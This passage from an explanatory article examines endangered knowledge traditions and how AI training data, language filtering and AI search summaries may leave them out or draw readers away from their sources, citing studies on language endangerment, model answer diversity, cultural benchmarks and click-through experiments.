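# Endangered knowledge traditions and AI summaries: what is at risk, how it is archived and what AI developers owe

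## What is an endangered knowledge tradition, and how could an AI summary displace it?

A knowledge tradition is a body of knowledge that a community or trade keeps alive by teaching it to newcomers. It is endangered when the teaching has stopped, or when so few people can still teach it that a handful of deaths would end it. *Holes in the web* (2025), an Aeon essay by Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies the design of AI systems at Cornell University, describes an example from India. Thannal, an organisation that revives natural building techniques, wants to recover the biopolymers that builders made from local plants before concrete and steel took over. Hardly anyone wrote the methods down. A few elders know them and explain them in their own languages, and the methods will be lost when those elders die. The last artisan who knew how to make a certain limestone-based brick died before Thannal's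 chief architect, Dharan Ashok, could learn it. The essay is about knowledge like this, which never reached the internet and so never reached the AI models trained on it.

A tradition's knowledge holders are the people who can teach it and whom the community or trade recognises as knowing it. How they teach varies. In northwestern Amazonia, people training to become healers spend years in isolation in the forest by day and sitting with the elders at night in a maloca, a communal house. There they learn the names and uses of plants together with the myths about them. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret, a biologist who studies plant knowledge, describes this training in Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany*. The healers' tradition is oral because it passes by speech, and Indigenous because an Indigenous people holds it. Many traditions are only one of these.

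Local knowledge need not belong to an Indigenous people. In the Walser-speaking villages of the Italian Alps, people learned about wild plants by walking, collecting and cooking together, without formal lessons. *Wild Food and Medicinal Plant Knowledge Amidst Biocultural and Linguistic Rarefaction* concludes that once these routines disappear, talk alone cannot keep the practical skill alive. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully put into words.

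In trades and small professions, newcomers usually learn on the job from someone senior, though more of the knowledge is written down in manuals and trade journals. Some trades have no manual, as Ashok's brick shows. The Neeruganti community of Bengaluru ran the city's chain of lakes for centuries and left no written record of how they did it. They controlled the flow of water, cleared silt from the tanks and advised farmers on which crops the year's rain would support.

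### Causes of loss that predate AI

Ethnobiologists, who study how people know and use plants and animals, tend to give the same few reasons why a community's young people no longer know what their grandparents knew. The introduction to *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush*, a study from Papua New Guinea, lists the usual ones: formal education, language loss, market forces, environmental damage and migration.

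Language loss is the easiest of these to count. As *Endangered Languages*, a page of the language catalogue Ethnologue, describes, it usually begins when parents start speaking a more dominant language to their children. The children grow up without the older language, and eventually nobody has it as a first language. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) gives Ethnologue's count of 3,193 endangered languages out of 7,159, or 44 per cent. Together they have 88.1 million first-language speakers, an average of about 27,600 each, but 463 languages have fewer than 100 and 110 have fewer than ten.

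The decline is also very old. *The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (Criado, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that put the peak of linguistic diversity between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, when there were roughly ten times as many languages as today. About four languages a year now lose their last speaker.

The broadest evidence on what endangers languages today comes from *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage et al., 2021). It tested 51 variables, from climate to education spending, to find the set that best accounted for how endangered each of 6,511 languages was, after allowing for similarities between related and neighbouring languages. Having few first-language speakers was the strongest predictor. More roads in the area and more years of schooling were also associated with greater endangerment. Languages that border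 many others were on average less endangered, probably because people in such places grow up multilingual without giving up their own language. The paper projects that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month.

Their best model explains 34 per cent of the variation, and they acknowledge its limits. Its schooling figures are national averages, and no global dataset records massacres, the punishment of people for speaking their language or the removal of children from their parents. All of these happened, and some of today's endangerment must result from them.

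Smaller studies describe how schooling and migration interrupt the passing of knowledge between generations. *How can our children learn from us about our way of life* reports that village chiefs and older people in Attapadi, South India, said children at residential schools miss the years in which they would have learned farming and forest skills by watching their elders. In *Institutionalized violence in schools and language displacement*, Mapuche speakers most often traced the loss of their language to the move to cities, where elders and children no longer shared a household. Some parents had deliberately stopped passing the language on, to spare their children the mistreatment they had suffered themselves. These accounts are testimony rather than measurement, but they offer an explanation of how the loss happens, which the global correlations do not.

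Changes in work can also endanger a knowledge tradition. In Issime, a Walser village, the share of the population working in agriculture fell from about half to a fifth in the fifty years before researchers did fieldwork there in 2010. In Bengaluru, distant dams and private boreholes replaced the lakes as water sources, and the Neerugantis looked for other jobs. Social workers now trying to restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice.

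Cámara-Leret and the ecologist Jordi Bascompte tried to estimate how much knowledge of medicinal plants is lost when a language dies. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* (2021), their data covered 3,597 plant species with 12,495 medicinal uses, reported by speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwestern Amazonia and New Guinea. They defined a use as a plant species paired with one of 20 broad medical categories, such as the digestive system or dental health, and counted it as unique if the records tied it to speakers of only one language. More than 75 per cent of the uses were unique. Threatened languages accounted for over 86 per cent of the unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia and 31 per cent in New Guinea, whereas fewer than 5 per cent of the plants were threatened.

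The broad categories make the estimate cautious, because if one people takes a plant for diarrhoea and another takes it for stomach cramps, the method counts both as the same use. Gaps in the record raise it, because a remedy looks unique if a botanist wrote it down in one village and nobody asked in the next. The highest regional figure, 91 per cent for northwestern Amazonia, is based on 645 plant species and 37 languages, and the plants came from a single 1990 book by the botanist Richard Schultes, according to Mongabay's *Extinction of Indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge*.

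A much larger study of Amazonian plant use gives a similar result. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, compiled 90,536 reports of plant use from 700 publications going back to 1504, and found that 74 per cent of the uses were each recorded in only one culture. But five cultures supplied 47 per cent of the reports, and half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups do not appear in the literature at all, so the true share could be quite different. If every threatened language in the sample vanished, the pool of recorded plant knowledge would shrink by 26 per cent, or by 61 per cent if the many reports from unnamed languages also came from threatened ones.

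Both projections assume that knowledge dies with its language, which the researchers themselves call a worst case. The two do sometimes decline together. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* found that students' skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how many birds and plant uses they knew. But Wilmar D'Angelis, a linguist at the University of Campinas, told Pesquisa FAPESP that some peoples in Brazil kept much of their ancestral knowledge after giving up the language, because they kept up the practices. Knowledge can also decline while the language survives. *When minority language persistence is not enough* found that this has happened to foraging knowledge in German- and Ladin-speaking parts of the Alps. In a few villages of southern Italy, *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* found that people stopped gathering the plants, then forgot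 the procedures, while the oldest residents still knew the names. Counts of endangered languages are therefore a rough measure of endangered knowledge, and in places like those villages they register its loss late.

### How an AI model comes to answer a question

The losses above happened without AI, which now gives people another place to take questions they once took to a neighbour, a book or an elder. Dennison cites a study of ChatGPT in which users sought practical guidance or information in about half of their queries.

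The model that writes an AI summary learns from text collected by web crawlers, programs that copy whatever web pages they can reach. Common Crawl, one of the largest public collections, contains more than 300 billion pages gathered over 18 years. Anything that nobody put online is missing, and so is most material behind a login or on untranscribed tapes.

Developers then filter the copies. They remove duplicates, spam, very short pages and pages whose language their software cannot identify, and often score the rest by how closely it resembles text they already consider good, such as encyclopaedia articles. An elder's account of a harvest, typed up with uneven spelling in a language few people speak, can fail several of these tests. The remaining pages, together with books and other material, form the training corpus, the collection of text, audio and images from which the model learns.

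During training, the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a stretch of the corpus. A program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. The model learns a fact that appears on thousands of pages much more reliably than one that appears once, which it may not learn at all. Developers then tune the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so the raters' tastes also shape what it writes.

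Dennison describes a further effect, which he calls mode amplification. Suppose 60 per cent of the mentions of favourite foods in the corpus are of pizza, 30 per cent of pasta and 10 per cent of biriyani. Asked a hundred times for a favourite food, a model will tend to answer "pizza" more than 60 times. Dennison attributes this to training on the most probable next word, which is not quite right, because a model that predicts well learns the 60/30/10 split. The narrowing mostly comes later. When a model writes, its software often raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With *T* at 0.5, the shares become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, although what the model learned has not changed. Tuning on ratings can also narrow the answers.

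Many systems add live retrieval. The software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches pages from a search index and gives passages from them to the model, which writes an answer from those passages and usually links to them. An AI summary is an answer of this kind, shown above or in place of the links to sources, as in Google's AI Overviews. Retrieval can surface a page that was too new for training or was filtered out of the training data, if the page is in the index and ranks high enough to be selected, but it cannot supply a method that only a few elders know and no one has recorded.

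### Three routes to loss

AI answers can harm a tradition by leaving it out or misdescribing it. Dennison spoke to a senior leader behind a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in four Asian and African countries. Its advice comes mostly from the databases of governments and development organisations, which rely on research literature. The leader acknowledged that the chatbot leaves out many local practices that might work, because that literature does not cover them. Official sources are also easier to defend if the advice goes wrong.

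Getting a practice into the literature is hard. Perumal Vivekanandan, who founded the Indian non-profit SEVA, has documented more than 8,600 local farming practices. Funders doubt the practices' scientific standing, and some universities have suggested that SEVA pay for the validation studies itself. These obstacles arise before any AI model is involved, and they help explain why the chatbot doesn't mention such practices.

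To show that AI systems omit knowledge, a researcher needs to ask knowledge holders what a good answer would contain and compare that with what the systems produce. To show harm, the researcher also needs evidence that people act on the poorer answer. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, a sacred plant preparation may be missing from a chatbot's answers because its holders want it kept out. An opinion article in the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026) argues that communities should be free to share some knowledge only under their own protocols and to keep some out of digital form altogether.

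AI summaries can displace a tradition by reducing visits to its source only where it has a written or recorded source that outsiders can consult, such as an archive's website or a community's online dictionary. People read the summary and do not go on to the source. Dennison points to a finding that Google users in the United States were less likely to click on results when an AI summary appeared. To test whether this also happens with knowledge traditions, researchers would need to compare visitor numbers for the sites that hold them, before and after summaries appeared for the relevant searches, with those for similar sites whose searches drew no summary. They would also need to know how much the missing visitors had contributed by bringing in income, sending corrections or coming to learn, because a site with a steady grant and few readers might lose half its traffic and carry on as before.

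The loss of learners is the most serious possibility and the hardest to document. People would ask the AI and stop learning from knowledge holders, so the teaching would lapse. Dennison's example is Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, which the state of Karnataka is bringing into its schools and colleges. He writes that he would be surprised if it included what Neeruganti elders know about looking after the local lakes. He is probably right, but this is a guess about what the tutor leaves out, and it doesn't show that any pupil would otherwise have learned from the elders. The stronger fear is that reliance on AI could cause knowledge collapse, a lasting narrowing or loss of shared human knowledge. That fear depends more on the loss of learners than on the other routes to displacement.

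To show that AI summaries displace a tradition, researchers would have to count its learners over several years in communities or trades that took up AI at different times but were otherwise alike. The last condition is hard to meet, because a district that gets cheap smartphones and chatbots may get a paved road and a secondary school in the same decade. Bromham and colleagues found that roads and schooling are already associated with endangerment. If fewer young people in the district then learn about the local plants, a before-and-after count cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the road's. Dennison writes that generative AI may speed up the erasure of local knowledge but "is not the root cause".

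## How much of this knowledge do AI models lack, and what do they say instead?

Nobody can say what share of human knowledge AI models lack, because nobody has a complete list of what people know. Researchers have instead counted the languages in training text and tested models on questions that experts in a tradition can grade.

### Which languages the training text is in

According to Dennison's essay in Aeon, 44 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, 0.2 per cent in Hindi and 0.04 per cent in Tamil, his mother tongue. Newer figures are similar. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well AI models handle 30 languages, lists English at 41.06 per cent of the March 2026 crawl and Tamil at 0.049 per cent, but does not include Hindi. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a collection of Indian-language web pages, also gives 0.2 per cent for Hindi, without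 dating the crawl, and 0.017 per cent of one crawl for Malayalam.

Dividing a language's share of the pages by its speakers' share of the world's population gives 1 if the two shares are equal. Burkert and colleagues give Tamil 85 million speakers, which is 1.06 per cent of about 8 billion people, the world population used in Roy and Roy's *Structural Silence* (2026). Tamil has 0.049 per cent of the pages, so its result is 0.046, less than a twentieth of its proportionate share. English has 1.5 billion speakers, including those who learned it as a second language, and 41.06 per cent of the pages, so its result is 2.2. Per speaker, the crawl holds about 47 times as many pages in English as in Tamil.

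The same sum for a few more of the languages that Burkert and colleagues list gives some surprising results:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population (%) | Share of pages, March 2026 (%) | Page share divided by population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 8.2 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.0094 | 0.049 | 5.2 |
| Polish | 40 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 4.1 |
| English | 1,500 | 18.75 | 41.06 | 2.2 |
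| Arabic | 370 | 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.06 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0044 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.075 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Icelandic and Fijian have almost the same number of speakers, yet Icelandic has several hundred times as many pages. Basque, with 750,000 speakers, has as many pages as Tamil. The number of speakers evidently matters less than whether they write online in that language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010 per cent of the pages, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to Filipinos mostly using English on the web. Engineers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or audio for training, however many people speak it. According to Dennison, about 97 per cent of the world's languages are low-resource.

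The figures are rough for small languages and for those with their own scripts because Common Crawl's software guesses each page's language. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts non-Latin scripts. Language is also only an indirect measure of knowledge. People have written a good deal in English about Tamil farming and Fijian fishing, and a model can learn from that writing, though it often gives an outsider's version.

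The datasets that developers share favour English more heavily than the web does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with Hugging Face, a site where developers publish datasets and models. English made up 42.1 per cent of the crawled pages, but English-only datasets made up 57.4 per cent of the Hugging Face material by size and 79.4 per cent of downloads. Arabic, which 4.1 per cent of people speak, made up 0.7 per cent of the pages and 0.2 per cent of the dataset volume.

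### Where a tradition drops out

Some knowledge is never written down, like the method for Ashok's limestone brick, and some is recorded only offline, in a family's book of remedies or a box of cassettes. The people who know most about local soils and seeds are often the least able to publish that knowledge. Roy and Roy cite a government survey of Bangladesh in which 36.5 per cent of rural people used the internet, compared with 71.4 per cent of people in towns, and only 9 per cent of individuals used a computer.

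Crawlers can still miss a community's website if few other sites link to it, because they start from a list of known addresses and follow links. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and it now asks volunteers for addresses of sites in other languages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, reported in September 2025 that 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many pages, but this is a small start for a collection of 300 billion pages.

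Software then guesses the language of each page, typically by comparing the page's letter sequences with profiles of the languages it covers. The detector that Vaughan describes covers 160 languages, while Ethnologue counts 7,159. A page in a language the detector doesn't cover gets a wrong label or none, so developers who build a corpus language by language have no reliable way to find such pages.

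Detectors also make mistakes with the languages they do cover. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set in 109 languages labelled with the help of volunteers, includes an English reference to an article on the names of Nigeria's states that one detector labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. It also includes a French list of headings for rating holiday lodgings, which another detector labelled as Maltese. These errors add stray English and French to the small amount of training text in Dagbani and Maltese. The reverse error would remove a real Dagbani page from that text and leave it to be judged as bad English. Common Crawl's published examples show only the first kind of error, so they don't show how much small-language text is mislabelled.

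Quality filters come next, and many apply a fixed threshold, such as a minimum number of words. Some languages express in one long word what takes a short sentence in English, so a threshold that suits English can throw out good pages in those languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes how average word counts differ between languages and even between portions of one dataset. FineWeb-2, another large web collection, uses thresholds adjusted for more than 1,000 languages, which took a lot of computing. DCAD-2000 instead removes pages that look abnormal, but a transcript of a chant or a planting calendar might look abnormal beside news articles in the same language. The dataset covers 2,282 languages, under a third of Ethnologue's count.

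The surviving text is a small fraction of a model's training data, and some languages are at a further disadvantage because of how that text is processed. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers designed the usual methods around the Latin alphabet, and Roy and Roy give the example of a phrase that takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. Each Bengali token carries less meaning, so a model needs more Bengali text to learn the same thing, but it gets far less.

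Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English passages into 29 languages and back, then compared the results with the originals to measure how much the amount of text in a language matters. Translation quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86, so each tenfold increase in share went with roughly the same gain in quality. The penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking in newer models.

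### Why the common answer comes first

A model can learn a rare practice during training and still almost never mention it. Suppose that 98 of every 100 texts about protecting stored grain recommend a commercial insecticide and two recommend mixing in the leaves of a local tree. A model that learned this split exactly would mention the leaves in one answer out of fifty, which is odds of 49 to 1 against. A temperature of 0.5, as in the earlier pizza example, squares those odds to 2,401 to 1. Most people ask a question once, so almost none of them would hear of the leaves.

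These odds depend on how the question is worded. If the user names the tree, the district or the people who use it, the question matches different texts, and the leaves may be the most common answer in them. Someone who already knows about the practice can therefore often get a model to describe it, but a farmer's grandchild who has never heard of it has no reason to include such a name.

The TALES study, summarised in Rathore's *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), found signs of this gap between what models have learned and what they write. Its 108 annotators, from 71 Indian regions, checked 540 AI-written stories about Indian cultures in 14 languages and found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of them. When asked directly about the same cultural content, the models answered about 77 per cent of questions correctly in English and about 60 per cent in Indian languages.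 Counting any story with a single error is a strict standard, but the models could often supply a fact on request that they had got wrong in a story.

Tuning models on people's ratings can widen the gap, because a rater who has never heard of a practice is unlikely to give a high rating to an answer that recommends it. English speakers are heavily over-represented among the people whose conversations are used for such ratings. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of chats with AI models to examine a popular ranking of chatbots by users' votes. English made up 76.3 per cent of the sample, but English speakers are an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian speakers together make up about 14 per cent of internet users, but each language appeared in only one conversation.

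In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tested how tuning affects the range of answers models give. They chose eight families of open models for which developers publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version tuned to answer users. They asked each model for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, in 64 wordings, each repeated 50 times. They also questioned larger tuned versions, four fast models from major developers and ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate, for a total of 92,800 answers. Another model extracted the proposed solutions, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics.

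Tuned models named renewable energy much more often than base models did, and mentioned social change or alternative economic systems much less. The headline figure, that renewable energy became "almost 50 times" more likely to appear, is a ratio of odds between the large tuned models and the smaller base ones. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the study's 44.7 gives about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent of answers, which is less than five times as many mentions. A repeat of the experiment on poverty and homelessness gave a similar pattern. The odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell about 22-fold.

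Some of this narrowing may come from the questions, which asked for one "concrete" solution in a single sentence. Tuned models follow such instructions more closely than base models, which may discuss social theory instead. The direction of the shift also varied. Tuning made the open models less likely to mention nuclear energy, but the four fast models mentioned it much more. ClimateGPT stayed closest to the spread of the base models. Peter and colleagues studied policy debates, in which every option has a large literature. A plant remedy described on three web pages has far less coverage to begin with than landlord reform.

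### How varied the answers are

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models) is the broadest measurement of variety in models' answers. The researchers questioned 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy, and the other 125 were people and events associated with 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 question templates, such as "write me an essay about". A model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

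Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species. The formula is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each distinct claim's share of all the claims. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. In the pizza example, shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent score about 2.5 out of a possible 3. After the temperature setting sharpens them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent, they score about 1.8.

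Variety rose over time in every family except Qwen, which counts against the belief that models are steadily becoming more uniform. Every model still scored below a plain web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic were 18.7 per cent more varied than answers from GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, with average scores of 3,110 and 2,621. Wright and colleagues regard this gap as a minimum, because their sample captured less of the variety in the search results than in the models' answers. They found that larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and think this may be because large models memorise more.

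The score counts false and true claims equally, so some of the web's variety may be error. Few people read forty pages on a topic, and someone who reads only the top result may see fewer views than someone who asks a chatbot twice.

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles on the same topics in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more in five countries and the local-language article significantly more in none. The researchers asked their questions in English, so questions in the local language might have given a different result. They also chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, so the study could not have included a lake-keeping tradition that nobody has written about. The gap for such traditions is probably much larger than 18.7 per cent.

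### What models get wrong about traditions

*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test on a single tradition. It has 4,719 questions about the causes, diagnosis and treatment of 467 diseases from the *Four Tantras*, the founding text of Tibetan medicine. Tibetan doctors diagnose by judging the balance of three humours (*rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*) and choose diet, habits, medicines and external treatments to restore it.

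Each of the 3,289 multiple-choice questions has one right answer and three wrong ones. A Tibetan specialist wrote one wrong answer using related Tibetan concepts. For the other two, a specialist described the case in neutral terms, and doctors of Chinese medicine and of biomedicine each gave the answer their own system would suggest. A model that mixes up the traditions will tend to choose one of these last two.

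With no worked example to follow, the six models got between about 39 and 59 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 75 per cent for random guessing. Qwen3.5 did best, with 60.55 per cent correct, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.10 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.61 per cent. The models did best on advice about daily habits, where GPT-5.4 reached 90.74 per cent, perhaps because the systems give overlapping advice. Scores for identifying the disease ranged from 31 to 50 per cent. On diet, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 15.71 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so something was drawing it to wrong answers.

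Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models drift systematically towards outside systems, some towards biomedicine and others towards Chinese medicine. They measure drift as the logarithm of the number of wrong answers from outside Tibetan medicine divided by the number from within it, and they count any value above zero as drift. But two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that picked its wrong answers at random would score about 0.69, and only values clearly above that are evidence of drift. The questions were also in Tibetan, and a model may get one wrong because it reads Tibetan badly. Asking the same questions in English would help to show whether that is the cause.

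Mixing also occurs in storytelling. Rathore describes an experiment by Rettberg and Wigers, who had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone settles a small local quarrel by reconnecting with tradition. The stories included superficial national markers, so a reader from elsewhere might not notice that the plot belonged to no particular people.

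In one study, Rathore asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short pieces drawn from three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, which performers sing in front of a painted scroll, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists, scoring very similar texts near 1. The models' pieces resembled their own tradition more than the other two. But each model's average outputs for different traditions still scored between 0.52 and 0.66 against each other, which Rathore takes as partial merging of the traditions. Short English stories about Indian heroes and villages would score well above zero whoever wrote them, so the finding needs a comparison with human retellings.

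Similarity scores were lower when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The score for the Rajasthani epic fell from 0.73 with English prompts to 0.47 with Hindi ones, and the score for the Bengali tales fell from 0.67 to 0.39. These drops may not mean that the stories were less accurate. The reference texts were English translations and the comparison software was built mainly for English, so even a faithful reply in Hindi or Bengali would probably score lower.

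In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) tested models with questions that they drew from Igbo cultural sources in southeastern Nigeria and had native speakers verify. They measured multiple-choice accuracy and had people rate the models' written answers for faithfulness to Igbo knowledge, richness, quality of language and appropriate use. The models' fluency was largely separate from their cultural knowledge, and models could pass multiple-choice questions by matching patterns without understanding the culture. Prompting in Igbo mostly worsened the language of the answers, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed better cultural knowledge when prompted in Igbo.

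A multiple-choice test can detect when a model confuses one tradition with another if the wrong options are well chosen, as they are in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it can't detect invented rituals or remedies because the model can only choose from the listed options. Finding inventions requires open-ended answers and a judge who knows the tradition. For a tradition with six living experts, some of those experts would have to judge the answers.

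*BhashaBench V1* (2025) also covers farming and medicine, with questions from Indian government and professional examinations in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, the classical Indian system of medicine. Models did well on law and poorly on Ayurveda, and they did better in English than in Hindi in every subject. Examination papers test the agriculture that colleges teach, so a model could score full marks without being able to describe any of the practices that Vivekanandan collected from farmers.

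### Web search, and knowledge that people keep back

Most of these tests give the model no search engine, so they understate how well models with web search do. In Wright and colleagues' study, supplying retrieved passages raised the estimated variety of a model's claims by about 70 per cent. The gain was greatest for general topics and for countries such as the United States, India and France, and it was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, and a search run from Addis Ababa might have found better sources on Ethiopia. A model with web search and a good edition of the *Four Tantras* would very likely beat the scores in *TreeProbe*, and stronger models have come out since.

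Search helps much less when the question is ordinary. If someone asks how to keep weevils out of rice, the top-ranked pages will mostly repeat the common advice. Peter and colleagues also warn that a model can keep emphasizing the same things even when the retrieved text emphasizes others, though they did not test this. Web search is a good remedy for traditions with a written literature, but it does almost nothing for oral ones like the Neerugantis'.

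The other reply, that holders deliberately withhold some knowledge, can't explain why Tamil has 0.049 per cent of the crawled pages, or why models misread a medical treatise that anyone may study. It may well explain part of the silence about ceremonies, though nobody knows how much. A test that marks a model down for failing to describe a secret initiation would penalise an outcome the holders chose, so test writers need to ask the holders first which questions are fair.

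Even if a rite is kept out of a model's training data, the model may answer questions about it with a plausible account assembled from the published ceremonies of neighbouring peoples. The rite's holders would then have to choose between leaving the invented account uncorrected and revealing enough of the real rite to correct it.

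## Do AI summaries draw readers away from the sources?

Many people reach a tradition's online sources, such as a community's dictionary or a museum's pages about a craft, through a search engine. Search brings 40 to 60 per cent of website visits for most cultural organisations, according to *The Impact of AI Overviews in the Cultural Sector* (Downs and Unitt, 2025), a report from a consultancy that advises museums and theatres. Google denies that its summaries are causing websites to lose many of these visits. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that reports of a decline used flawed methods (reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*).

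### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of Google's AI summaries with an experiment. Comparing a site's visits before and after Google introduced the summaries cannot isolate their effect, because much else changed on the web in the same years. They paid 1,065 people in the United States to keep a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded searches and clicks, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google. Of these people, 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

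Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, not counting advertisements, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summary the extension had removed. The summaries therefore reduced these clicks by about 38 per cent. On searches for which Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked almost equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), so the difference didn't come from one group clicking more in general. The trade news site PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision raised the estimated reduction to 39.8 per cent.

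Many searches would not have led to a visit anyway. Of the searches that would trigger a summary, 54 per cent ended without a click to an outside site when summaries were hidden, compared with 72 per cent when they were visible. People who saw summaries did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. The remaining visits were not more valuable either. Agarwal and Sen found that visitors spent about as long on the sites, and left as quickly, whether or not they had seen summaries. Links inside the summaries brought in only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

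The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. These nearly halved clicks, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Summaries further down made no difference. However, Google chooses where each summary goes, so the questions that get a top summary may also be the ones that a short answer satisfies best. The first link below a top summary lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. This matters for a site that is the leading authority on a small subject, which probably depends on ranking first.

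At the end, both groups gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. Over 95 per cent of them had noticed no change in the results page or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries took traffic from websites with no measurable improvement for users. But their survey asked about impressions and did not test whether people found correct answers, so it may have missed both benefits and harms.

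The participants were not typical of the people who might look up an endangered tradition. All of them lived in the United States, used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and signed up through Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies. The extension did not work on phones. Agarwal and Sen required a minimum of recent browsing, which excluded people who rarely use the web. Two weeks is too short to show whether people who lose the habit of opening sources eventually forget which sites exist.

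The AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search session, compared with 0.52 times per search for people using Google as usual. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have liked AI Mode more than most people would.

Ordinary browsing records show the same pattern. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. That figure may be slightly low, because the researchers checked only the first three cited links and collected the results pages in April, after the searches.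 The researchers did not control who saw a summary, so their comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, but the gap remained after they allowed for query length and form and for differences between people.

### Search visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes its traffic figures, so researchers can look for the same effect on a real site. Google gave AI Overviews to all its American users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until March 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to compare monthly visits from search engines to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. Each comparison covered about half a million articles. In the October 2026 version of the paper, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent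 relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the summaries had begun two months earlier, they found no fall, which suggests that the decline did not start before the summaries did.

Earlier drafts gave a much larger figure, about 15 per cent, which other papers still cite. The February 2026 draft counted all views of an article, including those that did not come from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also measured the effect by subtracting numbers of views, which gives a misleading result when one group of articles has far more readers than the other. The draft's own averages, with the four comparison languages combined in proportion to their number of articles, show the problem:

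| | Daily views per article before | Daily views per article after | Views lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | 242 | 16.6% |
| Four comparison languages | 153 | 133 | 21 | 13.5% |

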